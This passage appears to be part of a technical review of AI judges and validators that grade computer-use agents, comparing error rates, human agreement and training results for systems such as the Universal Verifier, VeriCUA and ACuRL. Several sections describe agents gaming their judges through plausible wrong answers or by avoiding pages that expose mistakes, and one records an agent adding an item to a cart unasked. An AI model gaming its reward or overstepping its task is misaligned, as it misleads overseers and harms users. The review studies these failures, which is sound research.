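On WebTailBench, Microsoft's test of less common web tasks, GPT-5.4 had a process success rate of 79.6 percent and an outcome success rate of 57.4 percent, so at least 28 percent of its process successes didn't achieve the user's goal. If the training tasks were similar, many of the selected examples probably fell short too. That may be acceptable for imitation, since the steps before an out-of-stock notice are worth copying, but some of those attempts may have failed because the agent made a mistake near the end. For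 tasks in synthetic copies of websites, Awadallah and colleagues judge success by database differences instead, because they found those judgments less noisy.

### Side effects

A rubric can't list every unwanted thing an agent might do, so the Universal Verifier checks for them in a separate pass. In one task, an agent that had to compare Amazon's and AutoZone's shipping options for a coolant sensor also added the sensor to a shopping cart. A side effect like this almost always reduces the outcome reward to 0, while the process reward falls by an amount that depends on how serious the side effect is.

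Earlier judges were very poor at detecting side effects. When Lù and colleagues asked a judge based on GPT-4o mini to flag them, only about 7 percent of its flags were correct. The version that caught the most found 76 percent of the real side effects, but its false alarms far outnumbered them. Detection is hard partly because side effects are rare. The Universal Verifier recorded at most two per hundred attempts in six sets of recordings, so even a judge that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of clean attempts would produce mostly false alarms.

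Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier's final verdicts but did not test its side-effect pass separately. The pass also depends on what the recording shows. If a click signs the user up for a newsletter and no later page mentions it, the screenshots contain little evidence of the signup. Echoverse's list of database differences would include the new subscription.

### Tests against people

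Raw agreement makes a judge look good when most attempts fail. If people mark 80 of 100 attempts as failures, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this. *Veritas* (2026), which uses it to test automatically written validators, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept the same share of passes but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that rejects everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.8, so κ is 0.

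CUAVerifierBench has two sets of recordings, both of Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks, and outside annotators working with Browserbase labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. These are the results for outcome verdicts:

| Judge and model | Set of 140: κ | False positives | False negatives | Set of 106: κ | False positives | False negatives |
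|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest κ and the fewest false positives on both sets, but it rejects nearly a third of the successes. Its κ of 0.58 on the second set is close to the 0.53 to 0.57 between two human annotators. Rosset and colleagues therefore claim that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

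The false positive rate of 0.08 is a better guide to new recordings than the rate of 0.01. The judge's main designer used the 140 attempts to improve it, so the lower rate partly reflects tuning to those examples. Both sets are also small. The set that produced the 0.08 rate contains about 89 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.04 to 0.15.

### Were the annotators corrected or swayed?

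The labels behind the 0.58 came from people who had seen the judge's verdict. The outside annotators first graded each attempt without it. They then read the judge's scores and its verdict and said whether they agreed. Comparing the judge with the labels from each stage gives very different results:

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
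| False negative rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The 0.58 differs from the 0.63 here because it is an average over three runs of the judge. Annotators changed 34 of their individual outcome verdicts, 33 of them to agree with the judge. Going by the published rates, annotators first counted about 29 of the 106 attempts as successes, and later only about 17.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator gave the agent credit for setting the right filters, but the judge flagged a cheaper car visible in the screenshot of the results. In another task, the agent found the names of a set of maps but never gave them to the user.

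Still, the annotators saw only one side of the argument, and no control group reviewed the recordings a second time without it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of programs that detect agent behaviour, warns about its own labels because reviewers who can see an automatic label tend to confirm it. Giving some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with a plausible explanation would show how easily they are swayed.

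A fair comparison with human agreement uses labels from the first stage, where the annotators' κ with each other was 0.57 and the Universal Verifier's κ with them was only 0.39. The revised labels also put WebVoyager and WebJudge at a disadvantage in the main comparison, because people had adjusted those labels toward the Universal Verifier's verdicts. The Universal Verifier's low false positive rate hardly depends on which labels are used, but it remains uncertain whether it rejects about a third of good attempts or closer to two thirds.

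Annotators sometimes agree closely with a judge even in blind tests. For CUA-Universe, Shi and colleagues had three annotators grade attempts without seeing the judge's scores, and the annotators found that only 5 of 480 attempts the judge accepted fell short of full success. But those attempts took place in applications the researchers ran themselves, not on live websites.

### How much the newer model contributes

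Rosset and colleagues write that their gains come from the judge's design, not the model it uses. The evidence supports this for κ. Moving from the WebVoyager judge to the Universal Verifier raises κ on the 140 attempts by about 0.2, whether both use GPT-4o or both use GPT-5.2. Switching to GPT-5.2 raises κ by only 0.12 for the WebVoyager judge and lowers it for WebJudge.

The model accounts for much more of the difference in false positives. On the 140 attempts, switching to GPT-5.2 alone cuts the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10, about four fifths of the way to the Universal Verifier's 0.01. WebJudge's rate falls from 0.22 to 0.07. When the Universal Verifier runs on GPT-4o, its rate is 0.36. On the 106 attempts, switching to GPT-5.2 closes about three fifths of the WebVoyager judge's gap with the Universal Verifier and less than half of WebJudge's.

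The newer model mostly makes a judge stricter, which causes the two older designs to reject many more successful attempts. The Universal Verifier's design lets it be just as strict while rejecting fewer of them. Developers with an older judge could get much of the protection against false positives just by changing the model, if they can accept discarding more successful attempts.

### From grading to training

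Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* calls the Universal Verifier the first verifier "accurate enough to trust as a reward model". Browserbase sells services built around the verifier. The experiments with Rosset and colleagues measured the verifier's agreement with people but did not train an agent by reinforcement learning.

The error-rate formula shows why the claim depends on the task. With a false positive rate of 0.08, a false negative rate of 0.31 and a true success rate of 5 percent, the judge passes

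0.05 × 0.69 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.0345 + 0.076 = 0.1105

or about 11 percent of attempts. Of those passes, 0.076/0.1105, or 69 percent, are false. At a true success rate of 50 percent, only about 10 percent of passes are false. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o would do far worse on the hard task, with 93 percent of its passes false.

These calculations assume that the error rates stay fixed, but they can change a lot from one agent to another. The WebVoyager judge had a κ of 0.70 when its designers tested it on their own agent, and 0.31 and 0.13 on Fara-7B, though the tasks and annotators were also different. *StructAgent* (2026) found that a judge modelled on WebJudge agreed with people on 86 percent of 150 attempts, while the original WebJudge had 64 percent agreement on the Browserbase set.

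Failures by a stronger agent may also be harder to spot. Using the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts as the reference, Rosset and colleagues found that WebJudge had a false positive rate of 0.23 when judging Fara-7B and 0.49 when judging GPT-5.

Training can raise the false positive rate further, because the rate is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose 95 attempts fail. In 80 of them the agent gets visibly stuck, and the judge rejects them all. In the other 15 the agent reaches the right page but gives a plausible wrong answer, and the judge passes half, so the overall rate is 7.5/95, or about 8 percent. Reinforcement learning discourages getting stuck but rewards plausible wrong answers half the time. If the agent stops getting stuck but still gives plausible wrong answers, the false positive rate rises to 50 percent without any change in the judge.

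*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* warns in its abstract that AI judges can favour fluent behaviour by other models, which would speed this up. The Universal Verifier has some protection because screenshots override the agent's claims. But the agent also chooses which pages to open, so it could learn to avoid the page that would reveal its mistake. Developers should therefore have people grade fresh samples of passed attempts throughout training, without seeing the judge's verdict.

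### Having an AI agent design the judge

The Universal Verifier contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions to AI models. Its main designer took three weeks and 32 experiments to reach a κ of about 0.7 on the 140 attempts. Rosset and colleagues then removed the instructions and asked a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to write new ones that would raise κ without raising the false positive rate. The agent had the code and the general design principles.

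The agent worked for about a day, or 5 percent of the expert's time, and its κ levelled off at around 0.55. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70 percent of the expert's quality, although 0.55/0.7 is closer to 80 percent. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors. The expert was better at seeing what many errors had in common, such as the judge failing good attempts over trivial details, and wrote general rules to address them. Newer models may be better at this.

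When the agent started from the expert's finished instructions, it improved on the expert's best result. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If an attempt earned at least 95 percent of the points, the judge must now name a specific critical problem before failing it.

Luck may explain part of this improvement. κ varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical instructions, and the agent found that one of its apparent successes was due to chance. The agent also tuned the judge on the same 140 attempts it used to measure its progress.

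### Reward models trained on video

A developer can train a smaller model to grade in a single pass instead of instructing a general model to grade in many steps. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, ExeVRM, which has 8 billion parameters. It receives the task instruction and a video with one frame per step, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so false claims there can't affect its prediction.

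Long recordings at a readable resolution take up a lot of memory, so ExeVRM drops large uniform areas of each frame, such as an empty desktop, and patches that have hardly changed since the last version it kept. This makes it practical to train on frames sharp enough to show small text. Raising the resolution from 360 to 720 lines and dropping these parts increased accuracy from 81.5 to 84.7 percent.

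Collections of human demonstrations contain few failures to learn from. Song and colleagues created more by taking a recording of successful work and having GPT-5.2 write an instruction that the recording doesn't satisfy. For instance, a recording of someone sorting a table by date might get an instruction to sort it by price.

On a test of 789 recordings, ExeVRM was 84.7 percent accurate, compared with 80.3 percent for Seed-2.0 Pro, a large ByteDance model, and 75.0 percent for GPT-5.2. But its advantage came from the parts of the test drawn from the demonstration collections, where many failures are recordings paired with the wrong instruction, like those it trained on. On real attempts by agents, it scored 82.5 percent, the same as GPT-5.2 and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1 percent.

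The real attempts are the better guide to training, and ExeVRM's results on them imply a false positive rate of about 13 percent. All of these attempts came from ten desktop tasks, so ExeVRM's accuracy on live websites could be quite different. Many web tasks also require the agent to answer a question, and ExeVRM can't grade an answer that never appears on the screen.

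## VeriCUA: validators that inspect the machine after the attempt

A judge that reads a recording can't assess what never appeared on the screen, such as whether the agent saved a file. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, give two examples in which a judge failed a correct attempt because it lacked evidence. In one, the agent changed a spreadsheet from the command line, and the open window still displayed the old values. In the other, the media player VLC displayed the right interface, but no screenshot could confirm that the program had stored the setting. Of the 321 desktop attempts in their test, only 40 come from tasks that a judge can usually assess from the screen. The rest require opening an output file or reading a stored setting. (This Shi led neither Scale AI's audit nor CUA-Universe.)

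The missing evidence is still on the machine when the agent stops, and a validator can look for it before the machine is reset. Checkers do this too, but someone has to write one for each task. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent instead. For example, after an agent tried to take two photos on a phone, the second agent opened the gallery and looked for two new pictures. Inspecting the result is easier than doing the task, but it still often fails. On a set of Android tasks, one agent succeeded at 66.7 percent of inspections, in about 6 steps each, and at 53.6 percent of the tasks, in about 15 steps each.

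Two systems from October 2026 develop this idea in different ways, and both have the name VeriCUA. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, train a judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, at Google and the University of Hong Kong, use an untrained model with strict rules of evidence and let it return no verdict. (This Wang led neither CUA-Gym nor WildAWM.)

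### Learning what to check

Wang and colleagues divide the work between the judge and a fixed second model, the probe, which operates the software. The judge receives the task, a list of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five criteria and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The attempt passes if all are satisfied and fails if any is violated. Otherwise, the judge sends the unresolved criteria to the probe, which has up to 15 steps on the screen to find evidence and is instructed not to save, edit or delete anything. The probe returns screenshots and updated marks, and the judge then decides again or can start one more round.

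The wording of the judge's request can determine whether the probe settles the question. For a task that required speaker notes on every slide, an untrained GPT-5.4 judge asked for a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge asked for a slide with missing notes and stopped when the probe found one. In another case, the judge had to confirm that a presentation feature was off. The trained judge told the probe which menu held the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. Without that hint, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

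If a task requires notes on every slide, one slide without notes is enough to fail the attempt, but passing it requires evidence about every slide. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires another validator to have evidence covering the whole set before it passes a criterion that says "all" or "every".

### One inspection per final state

Training a judge by group comparison would involve having it inspect the same final state several times. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't possible, because each final state comes from a single, partly random run. Replaying the agent's actions may lead to a different state, two states with identical screenshots can contain different files, and the clicks made during an inspection change the state. They therefore allow one inspection per final state and calculate the advantage from the judge's rewards across the different final states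 in a batch.

With no second inspection for comparison, nothing else reveals whether the first was necessary, so the reward also depends on whether the judge used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the checker | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Disagrees with the checker | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or unusable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let q₀ be the chance that the judge is right from the recording alone, and q₁ the chance that it is right after an inspection. Ignoring undecided verdicts, the expected reward is 1.7q₀ − 0.7 without an inspection and q₁ − 0.3 with one. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time after an inspection, inspecting raises the expected reward whenever q₀ is below about 76 percent. Oddly, an inspection that adds no information still raises the expected reward when q₀ is below 57 percent, because the penalty for a wrong verdict is smaller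 after an inspection.

Comparing different final states also adds noise. Suppose a batch has only four cases, and the judge gets three easy ones right without the probe. The fourth can't be judged from the recording, so the judge uses the probe and gets it right. The reward for that case is 0.7, below the batch mean of 0.925, so training discourages a necessary inspection. Such errors tend to average out in larger and more varied batches.

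Better engineering could remove the constraint. Sun and colleagues save a snapshot of the phone emulator after each attempt and restore it in about 15 seconds, so any number of inspections can start from the same state. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider snapshots of desktop machines too slow and bulky, but they run several inspections in a row on one machine by letting the validator read its state but not change it.

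Replaying attempts may also work better than Wang and colleagues suggest. Shi and colleagues replayed 327 recorded attempts three times each and found only six unstable. But their test supports the worry that inspecting the machine disturbs it. They ran each task's checker after the validator finished. The checker counted 171 successes when the validator only looked at screenshots, but 152 to 164 when it inspected the machine. Some of that difference may come from the replays, but a validator that alters a file before the checker reads it can turn a success into a failure. Wang and colleagues avoid this by recording the checker's verdict before the probe starts.

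### Does a larger model check better?

Wang and colleagues tested their judges on 414 desktop attempts, 100 phone attempts and 100 web attempts. The reference labels came from each test's own checkers. The figures below are the percentages of verdicts that agreed with those labels:

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 4 billion parameters | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
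| Untrained, Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| Untrained, GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Trained, 1 billion parameters | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The untrained judges average between 68 and 70 percent, except for one with 1 billion parameters, which averages 50.5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checking strategy matters more than the size of the model, but size also matters at the bottom of the range. The average gives the three tests equal weight, which hides a large difference on the desktop. GPT-5.4 beats the untrained small model there by 8 points and ties with the trained one. Its average is low mainly because of the phone test, where it scores almost 10 points below the small model, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

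So training gave a small model the desktop checking ability of a much larger one. This is useful in practice, because a training run needs a verdict on every attempt. The trained judge also sent the probe on shorter searches, using about half as many probe tokens as GPT-5.4 with examples in its instructions. (Tokens are the units of text and image data that a model processes.)

Most of the judge's improvement came from imitation. Training it on about 1,270 of Kimi-K2.6's inspections that had led to the right verdict raised its desktop agreement from 73.7 to 79.4 percent, and reinforcement learning then added another 2.6 points. The probe matters less than the judge, since agreement stayed at 82 percent when a 4-billion-parameter probe replaced the 35-billion-parameter one.

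### What agents learned from the verdicts

Wang and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve one application. They held out another 74 tasks that involve several applications. Their measure is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in four attempts, and their percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

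| Source of the reward | Practised tasks solved (of 206) | Held-out tasks solved (of 74) | All (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| Judge that sees only screenshots | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| Untrained judge with the probe | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| Trained judge with the probe | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The final agent's reported gains over the same agent before any training are 3.21 points overall (nine tasks) and 5.40 points on the held-out set (four tasks). It beat an agent that learned from the untrained judge by four tasks overall and two on the held-out set, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on the checkers' own verdicts, although these tasks have checkers, so the experiment can't show how much the judge's mistakes hurt the agent's performance.

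The conditions probably favoured the judge. It had trained on 280 OSWorld tasks, the combined total of the 206 and the 74. If these were the same tasks, the judge had already learned from checkers' verdicts on the tasks where it was now assigning rewards.

It also called the probe on only 4.28 percent of the agent's attempts, so most of its advantage over the untrained judge during this run must have come from reading recordings better. It agreed with the checkers on 81.4 percent of attempts, compared with 77.8 percent for the untrained judge. Its false negative rate was 4.6 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for the untrained judge.

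Most of the remaining errors are wrong passes, which are more harmful than wrong failures. The judge disagreed with the checkers on 18.6 percent of attempts. Wrong failures and undecided verdicts account for at most 5 percentage points of that, so on at least 13 percent of attempts the judge rewarded work that the checkers had failed. The reward schedule penalises both errors equally, but a heavier penalty for wrong passes would be easy to add.

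### Saving a note under strict rules of evidence

Sun and colleagues' validator first finds out which applications the machine has, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised. It then writes requirements, gathers evidence through the screen or with read-only code, and links each finding to the inspection that produced it. The control program rejects any finding linked to an inspection that never took place. Fixed rules then mark each requirement as met, unmet or unknown.

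Those rules separate observations from claims. A file, a database entry or a screenshot taken after an action can support a requirement. The validator can use the agent's own report of success to decide where to look, but not as proof. *StateAct* (2026) applies a stricter check when an agent tries to finish a task. The checking model never sees the agent's account, and it ignores evidence in side files that the agent created.

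Sun and colleagues use the saving of a note as an example of a request that leaves details open. Suppose the instruction is "Save a note called Groceries with the text 'milk, eggs'." (The details are invented.) The validator discovers that the notes application stores its notes in a database. That tells it where to look, but the location doesn't become a requirement, because the user didn't ask for one. The requirements are that a new note called Groceries exists and that it contains the right text. What the validator finds determines the verdict:

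| Evidence found | Status of the requirements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it saved the note | Both unknown | None |
| The note's title and text in an open editing window | Both unknown | None |
| A new database entry with the right title and text | Both met | Success |
| No such entry in the database | Both unknown | None |
| No such entry, and no such note in the application's own list | First one unmet | Failure |

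The validator can confirm that the agent saved the note by finding a stored entry. The text in the window isn't enough by itself, because it could vanish when the application closes. To conclude that the agent failed, the validator needs two separate pieces of evidence, because a single empty search may only mean that the validator looked in the wrong place. It can also compare the storage with a record made before the attempt, so that it doesn't mistake an old note called Groceries for the agent's.

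### Fewer false positives, but some cases undecided

Sun and colleagues compared their validator with a judge that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but saw only the instruction and the final screenshot:

| Test | False positive rate, screenshot judge | False positive rate, VeriCUA | Cases decided | Correct when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
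| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

A judge with one screenshot is easy to beat, so a better comparison for VeriCUA is a checking script that the same model wrote for each task and ran once on the machine. The script could read the same files as VeriCUA, but its false positive rate on OSWorld was 25.9 percent, almost as high as the screenshot judge's, so access to the machine is not enough. Because the model wrote the scripts without inspecting the machine first, they sometimes searched the wrong place, and they had to return a verdict even when they had found nothing useful. In one phone task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The script and the screenshot judge both passed the attempt, but VeriCUA counted the new clips and failed it.

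The false positive rates are low partly because Sun and colleagues count undecided cases as failures. On OSWorld, the published percentages imply that VeriCUA left about 79 of 361 attempts undecided, and that about 42 of these had succeeded. VeriCUA credited 71.3 percent of the successful attempts, while the screenshot judge credited 75.0 percent.

A developer could leave out undecided attempts instead of counting them as failures. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and the validator passes two of those, leaves the other two undecided, and fails the four unsuccessful attempts. If undecided attempts count as failures, the two unrecognised successes get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the real failures. If the developer leaves them out, the recognised successes get +1.41, the real failures get −0.71, and the undecided attempts have no effect.

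But if undecided attempts are dropped and one kind of failure always leaves the validator undecided, training never discourages that failure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* marks an undecided criterion as unmet and adds a label for missing evidence, so developers can either count these attempts as failures or drop them. Sun and colleagues didn't train an agent on their verdicts, so they don't show which policy works better.

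VeriCUA decides more cases when it has more access to the machine or makes more inspections. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45 percent of cases when it had to work through the screen and 82 percent when it could also read files and databases. It gave three false positives in each setting. The evidence rules probably account for much of the difference in decided cases, since they require stored evidence for a pass. Cui and colleagues' desktop system has no such rule, and removing its command-line access lowered agreement by only 1.1 points, while removing screen control lowered it by 3.7. On a harder set of phone attempts, three VeriCUA inspections together decided 78 percent of cases, and a fourth that could examine images raised this to 87 percent.

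Each inspection takes about 100 seconds. At that rate, inspecting all two million attempts in a CUA-Gym training run would take about 56,000 machine-hours, or 28 hours across CUA-Gym's 2,000 virtual machines. A developer could reduce this time by inspecting only when the recording is inconclusive, as Wang and colleagues' judge does.

### Reference labels with errors of their own

All the live-machine agreement figures for both systems are measured against checkers, which make mistakes. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of OSWorld tasks have errors that make them invalid. Sun and colleagues report that in about 18 of their 28 false positives on OSWorld, the official checker had wrongly failed a successful attempt. Correcting those 18 labels would leave 10 false positives among 183 failures, or about 5 percent. The screenshot judge would also improve, but even if it had passed all 18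 of those attempts, its false positive rate would still be about 21 percent.

This audit covers only disagreements in which VeriCUA passed an attempt, so it can't reveal errors that VeriCUA and the checker share. Cui and colleagues instead reviewed every pass and failure by hand for 361 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no wrong passes, but two annotators agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 attempts recorded as failures had succeeded. That is 21 percent, compared with 14 percent in Dong and colleagues' smaller OSWorld sample. Cui and colleagues' validator agreed with the checkers on 83.1 percent of the attempts and with the corrected labels on 92.9 percent.

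Because 34 of the checkers' 361 labels are wrong, a perfect validator would agree with them only 90.6 percent of the time. The 82 percent agreement on OSWorld may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks, and small differences between validators may partly reflect which ones make the same mistakes as the checkers.

These errors matter more for Wang and colleagues than for Sun and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues train their judge on the labels. One task in Cui and colleagues' audit is to change Chrome's language to Korean. An agent did this from the command line, but the checker marked the attempt as a failure. A judge trained on that verdict would lose reward for recognising the success, and could learn to reject command-line solutions in general. Wang and colleagues don't compare their judge with human labels, so some of its gain may come from learning to reproduce the checkers'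 errors.

Generating more tasks wouldn't solve this. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes an automatic generator of tasks and checkers. The generated checkers agreed with experts on 82.5 percent of 160 attempts, and on 78.0 percent of those from OSWorld.

### From desktop tasks to phones and websites

Wang and colleagues can train their judge only on tasks that have checkers, but its main use would be on tasks that don't. The method is therefore worthwhile only if the skill carries over. They trained it on OSWorld alone, so the phone and web tests measure this directly. These are the gains in agreement, in percentage points:

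| Size of the judge | Desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 billion parameters | 24.8 | 16.8 | 21.8 |

The largest judge kept about half of its desktop gain on phones and very little of it on websites. Each of those two tests had 100 attempts, and the gains were about four attempts on phones and one on websites, so the web result is compatible with no transfer.

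The smaller judges improved on every test, but part of the gain may come from learning to reach a verdict at all. Before training, the smallest judge agreed with the web labels only 40.5 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, and an undecided or unusable answer counts as a disagreement. Learning to reach a verdict is more likely to help with a different application than learning where a particular application keeps a setting.

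Only the judge had to adapt, but the phone test also used a different probe, a model with 32 billion parameters. A developer moving to a new platform would still need a probe that can operate it.

The web result also doesn't make the judge a dependable source of rewards. If its 62.8 percent agreement means that it judges successes and failures each correctly 62.8 percent of the time, then on a task with a 5 percent success rate, about 92 percent of the attempts it passed would be failures.

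Two other experiments suggest that a developer can skip this training by paying for a stronger validator. Cui and colleagues used an untrained validator to reward a 7-billion-parameter agent on about 6,000 generated tasks. The agent's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4 to 34.3 percent, compared with about 30.5 percent with rewards from Dai and colleagues' earlier method.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues compared a validator with checkers as the source of rewards. Their agent scored 34.9 percent on OSWorld when checkers supplied the rewards, and 34.0 percent when an untrained validator that inspected the machine supplied them on the same tasks. With the same validator and generated tasks that had no checkers, it scored 33.5 percent. The agent scored almost as high with the validator as with checkers, but Shi and colleagues don't report its score before training, so we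 can't tell how much it learned.

These validators use many tokens. The one that Shi and colleagues used for training averaged about 139,000 tokens per verdict in their tests, compared with about 3,000 for the same model judging from two screenshots. All of these training experiments used desktop tasks in virtual machines, where an inspection can do no lasting harm. In a real mailbox, even opening a message to check it can mark it as read.

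## ACuRL: training an agent on a judge's verdicts

Wang and colleagues trained their inspecting judge on tasks that already had checkers. For most specialised software, nobody has written any. An observatory can install its astronomy program in a virtual machine and reset it after every attempt, but it has no practice tasks and no way to score them. Agents often do badly in such programs. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, report that Claude 3.7 solved 37 percent of tasks on OSWorld but only 10 percent on ScienceBoard, a later test in scientific software. Their system, ACuRL, lets an agent practise in an unfamiliar application on tasks that one AI model writes and another scores. (This Xue also led the work on WebJudge, but not EvoCUA.)

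### Explore, practise, and get harder tasks

The agent first clicks around the application without a goal while ACuRL records its actions and screenshots. The agent then opens sample files from the web, such as slide decks and emails, and looks through them without editing them. GPT-5 writes tasks based on these records, so that the tasks involve things the program can do with content that exists. People reviewed 144 of the tasks and found only 8 invalid, mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, or the program lacked a feature.

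The agent first attempts some basic tasks, which show GPT-5 what it can already do. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. GPT-5 writes 256 tasks.
2. The agent trains for 75 updates, each based on 16 tasks with eight attempts per task. A judge called CUAJudge supplies the rewards.
3. The agent attempts every task eight more times, and CUAJudge's verdicts give a success rate for each.
4. GPT-5 uses those success rates to write the next round's tasks.

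| Success rate on a task | What GPT-5 writes next |
|---|---|
| Above 70% | A harder task with a different goal |
| 30% to 70% | A task of similar difficulty in a new situation |
| Below 30% | A simpler task that practises one skill the old task needed |

In the email program Thunderbird, one first-round task was to create a folder and move two messages into it. By the third round, the agent had to set up a saved search for recent messages with attachments.

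CUAJudge extends WebJudge's method of checking key points against selected screenshots. It also compares the first and last screenshots, and it must cite a screenshot and an action as evidence for each key point. Under its instructions, it must fail any attempt that makes unrelated changes. But like WebJudge, it works only from the recording.

### What the agents learned

Xue and colleagues trained six copies of UI-TARS-1.5, an agent with 7 billion parameters, each in a different application for three rounds, and then tested every copy in all six applications. The tasks came from existing tests and checkers did nearly all the scoring, so CUAJudge's errors couldn't inflate these results. The last column below averages the results of the five agents trained in other applications.

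| Application | Test tasks | Before training | After practice in it | After practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 107 | 31.1% | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 107 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Writer (documents) | 83 | 10.8% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 35.5% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 31 | 10.8% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 33 | 17.2% | 24.2% | 18.0% |

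In all six applications, agents improved more when they had practised in that application than when they had practised in another. Some of the improvement was general, especially in Thunderbird, where agents that had practised only in other applications still gained 8.5 points on average. Xue and colleagues describe the gains as 4 to 22 percent, but the gain in Calc was only 2.5 points, or about three tasks. The 22-point gain in Thunderbird is also about three tasks, because its test is so small.

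Fresh tasks made a large difference. When the agent kept practising the first round's Impress tasks, its score fell slightly, from 34.2 percent after 75 updates to 32.6 percent after 225. With new tasks each round, it reached 40.7 percent. When GPT-5 wrote the new tasks without seeing the agent's results, the final score was 36.4 percent. That gap of about four points appeared in the first round and didn't grow, so most of the benefit of using the agent's results came from setting the right difficulty at the start.

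### Were older skills lost?

Training in one application did little harm to the agent's performance in others. The largest drop was in Celestia after training in Calc, from 17.2 to 13.1 percent, a difference of one or two tasks. However, the agent had little skill to lose in Celestia because it started at only 17 percent.

Training in several applications in turn is a harder test. An agent that had reached 40.7 percent in Impress fell to 36.7 percent there after practising in KAlgebra, then to 33.9 percent after also practising in Calc, losing about 70 percent of its earlier gain. Over the same training, its average across all six applications rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent. That average supports Xue and colleagues' conclusion that ACuRL avoids catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old skills during new training, but an office that had trained its agent on slides first would notice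 the decline in Impress.

### Did the agents learn to fool the judge?

People graded 288 attempts from the three rounds and agreed with CUAJudge on 93.7 percent of them. Of the attempts it passed in the first round, 98.0 percent had actually succeeded, compared with 89.1 percent in the second and 95.8 percent in the third. The share did not decline steadily, although 96 attempts per round are too few to detect a small decline.

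The judge did less well on 1,444 public OSWorld recordings, where it agreed with the checkers 87.5 percent of the time. It agreed with them on 89.4 percent of attempts by OpenAI's o3, but only 42.1 percent of the o3 attempts it passed had succeeded according to the checkers. This is partly because o3 rarely succeeded; the published figures imply a rate of about 9 percent. ACuRL adjusts difficulty by breaking up tasks that the agent rarely completes, which keeps true successes common enough to outnumber the failures that the judge passes.

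An independent test of CUAJudge was less favourable. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two agents in three parts of OSWorld, using four sources of reward, and scored the results with checkers. Their own judge, also called SeekJudge, turns the recording into a text timeline, then queries the screenshots one at a time. Its reward also reflects the quality of individual steps.

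| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5, new tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B, new tasks | Rise in the judge's pass rate that checkers didn't confirm |
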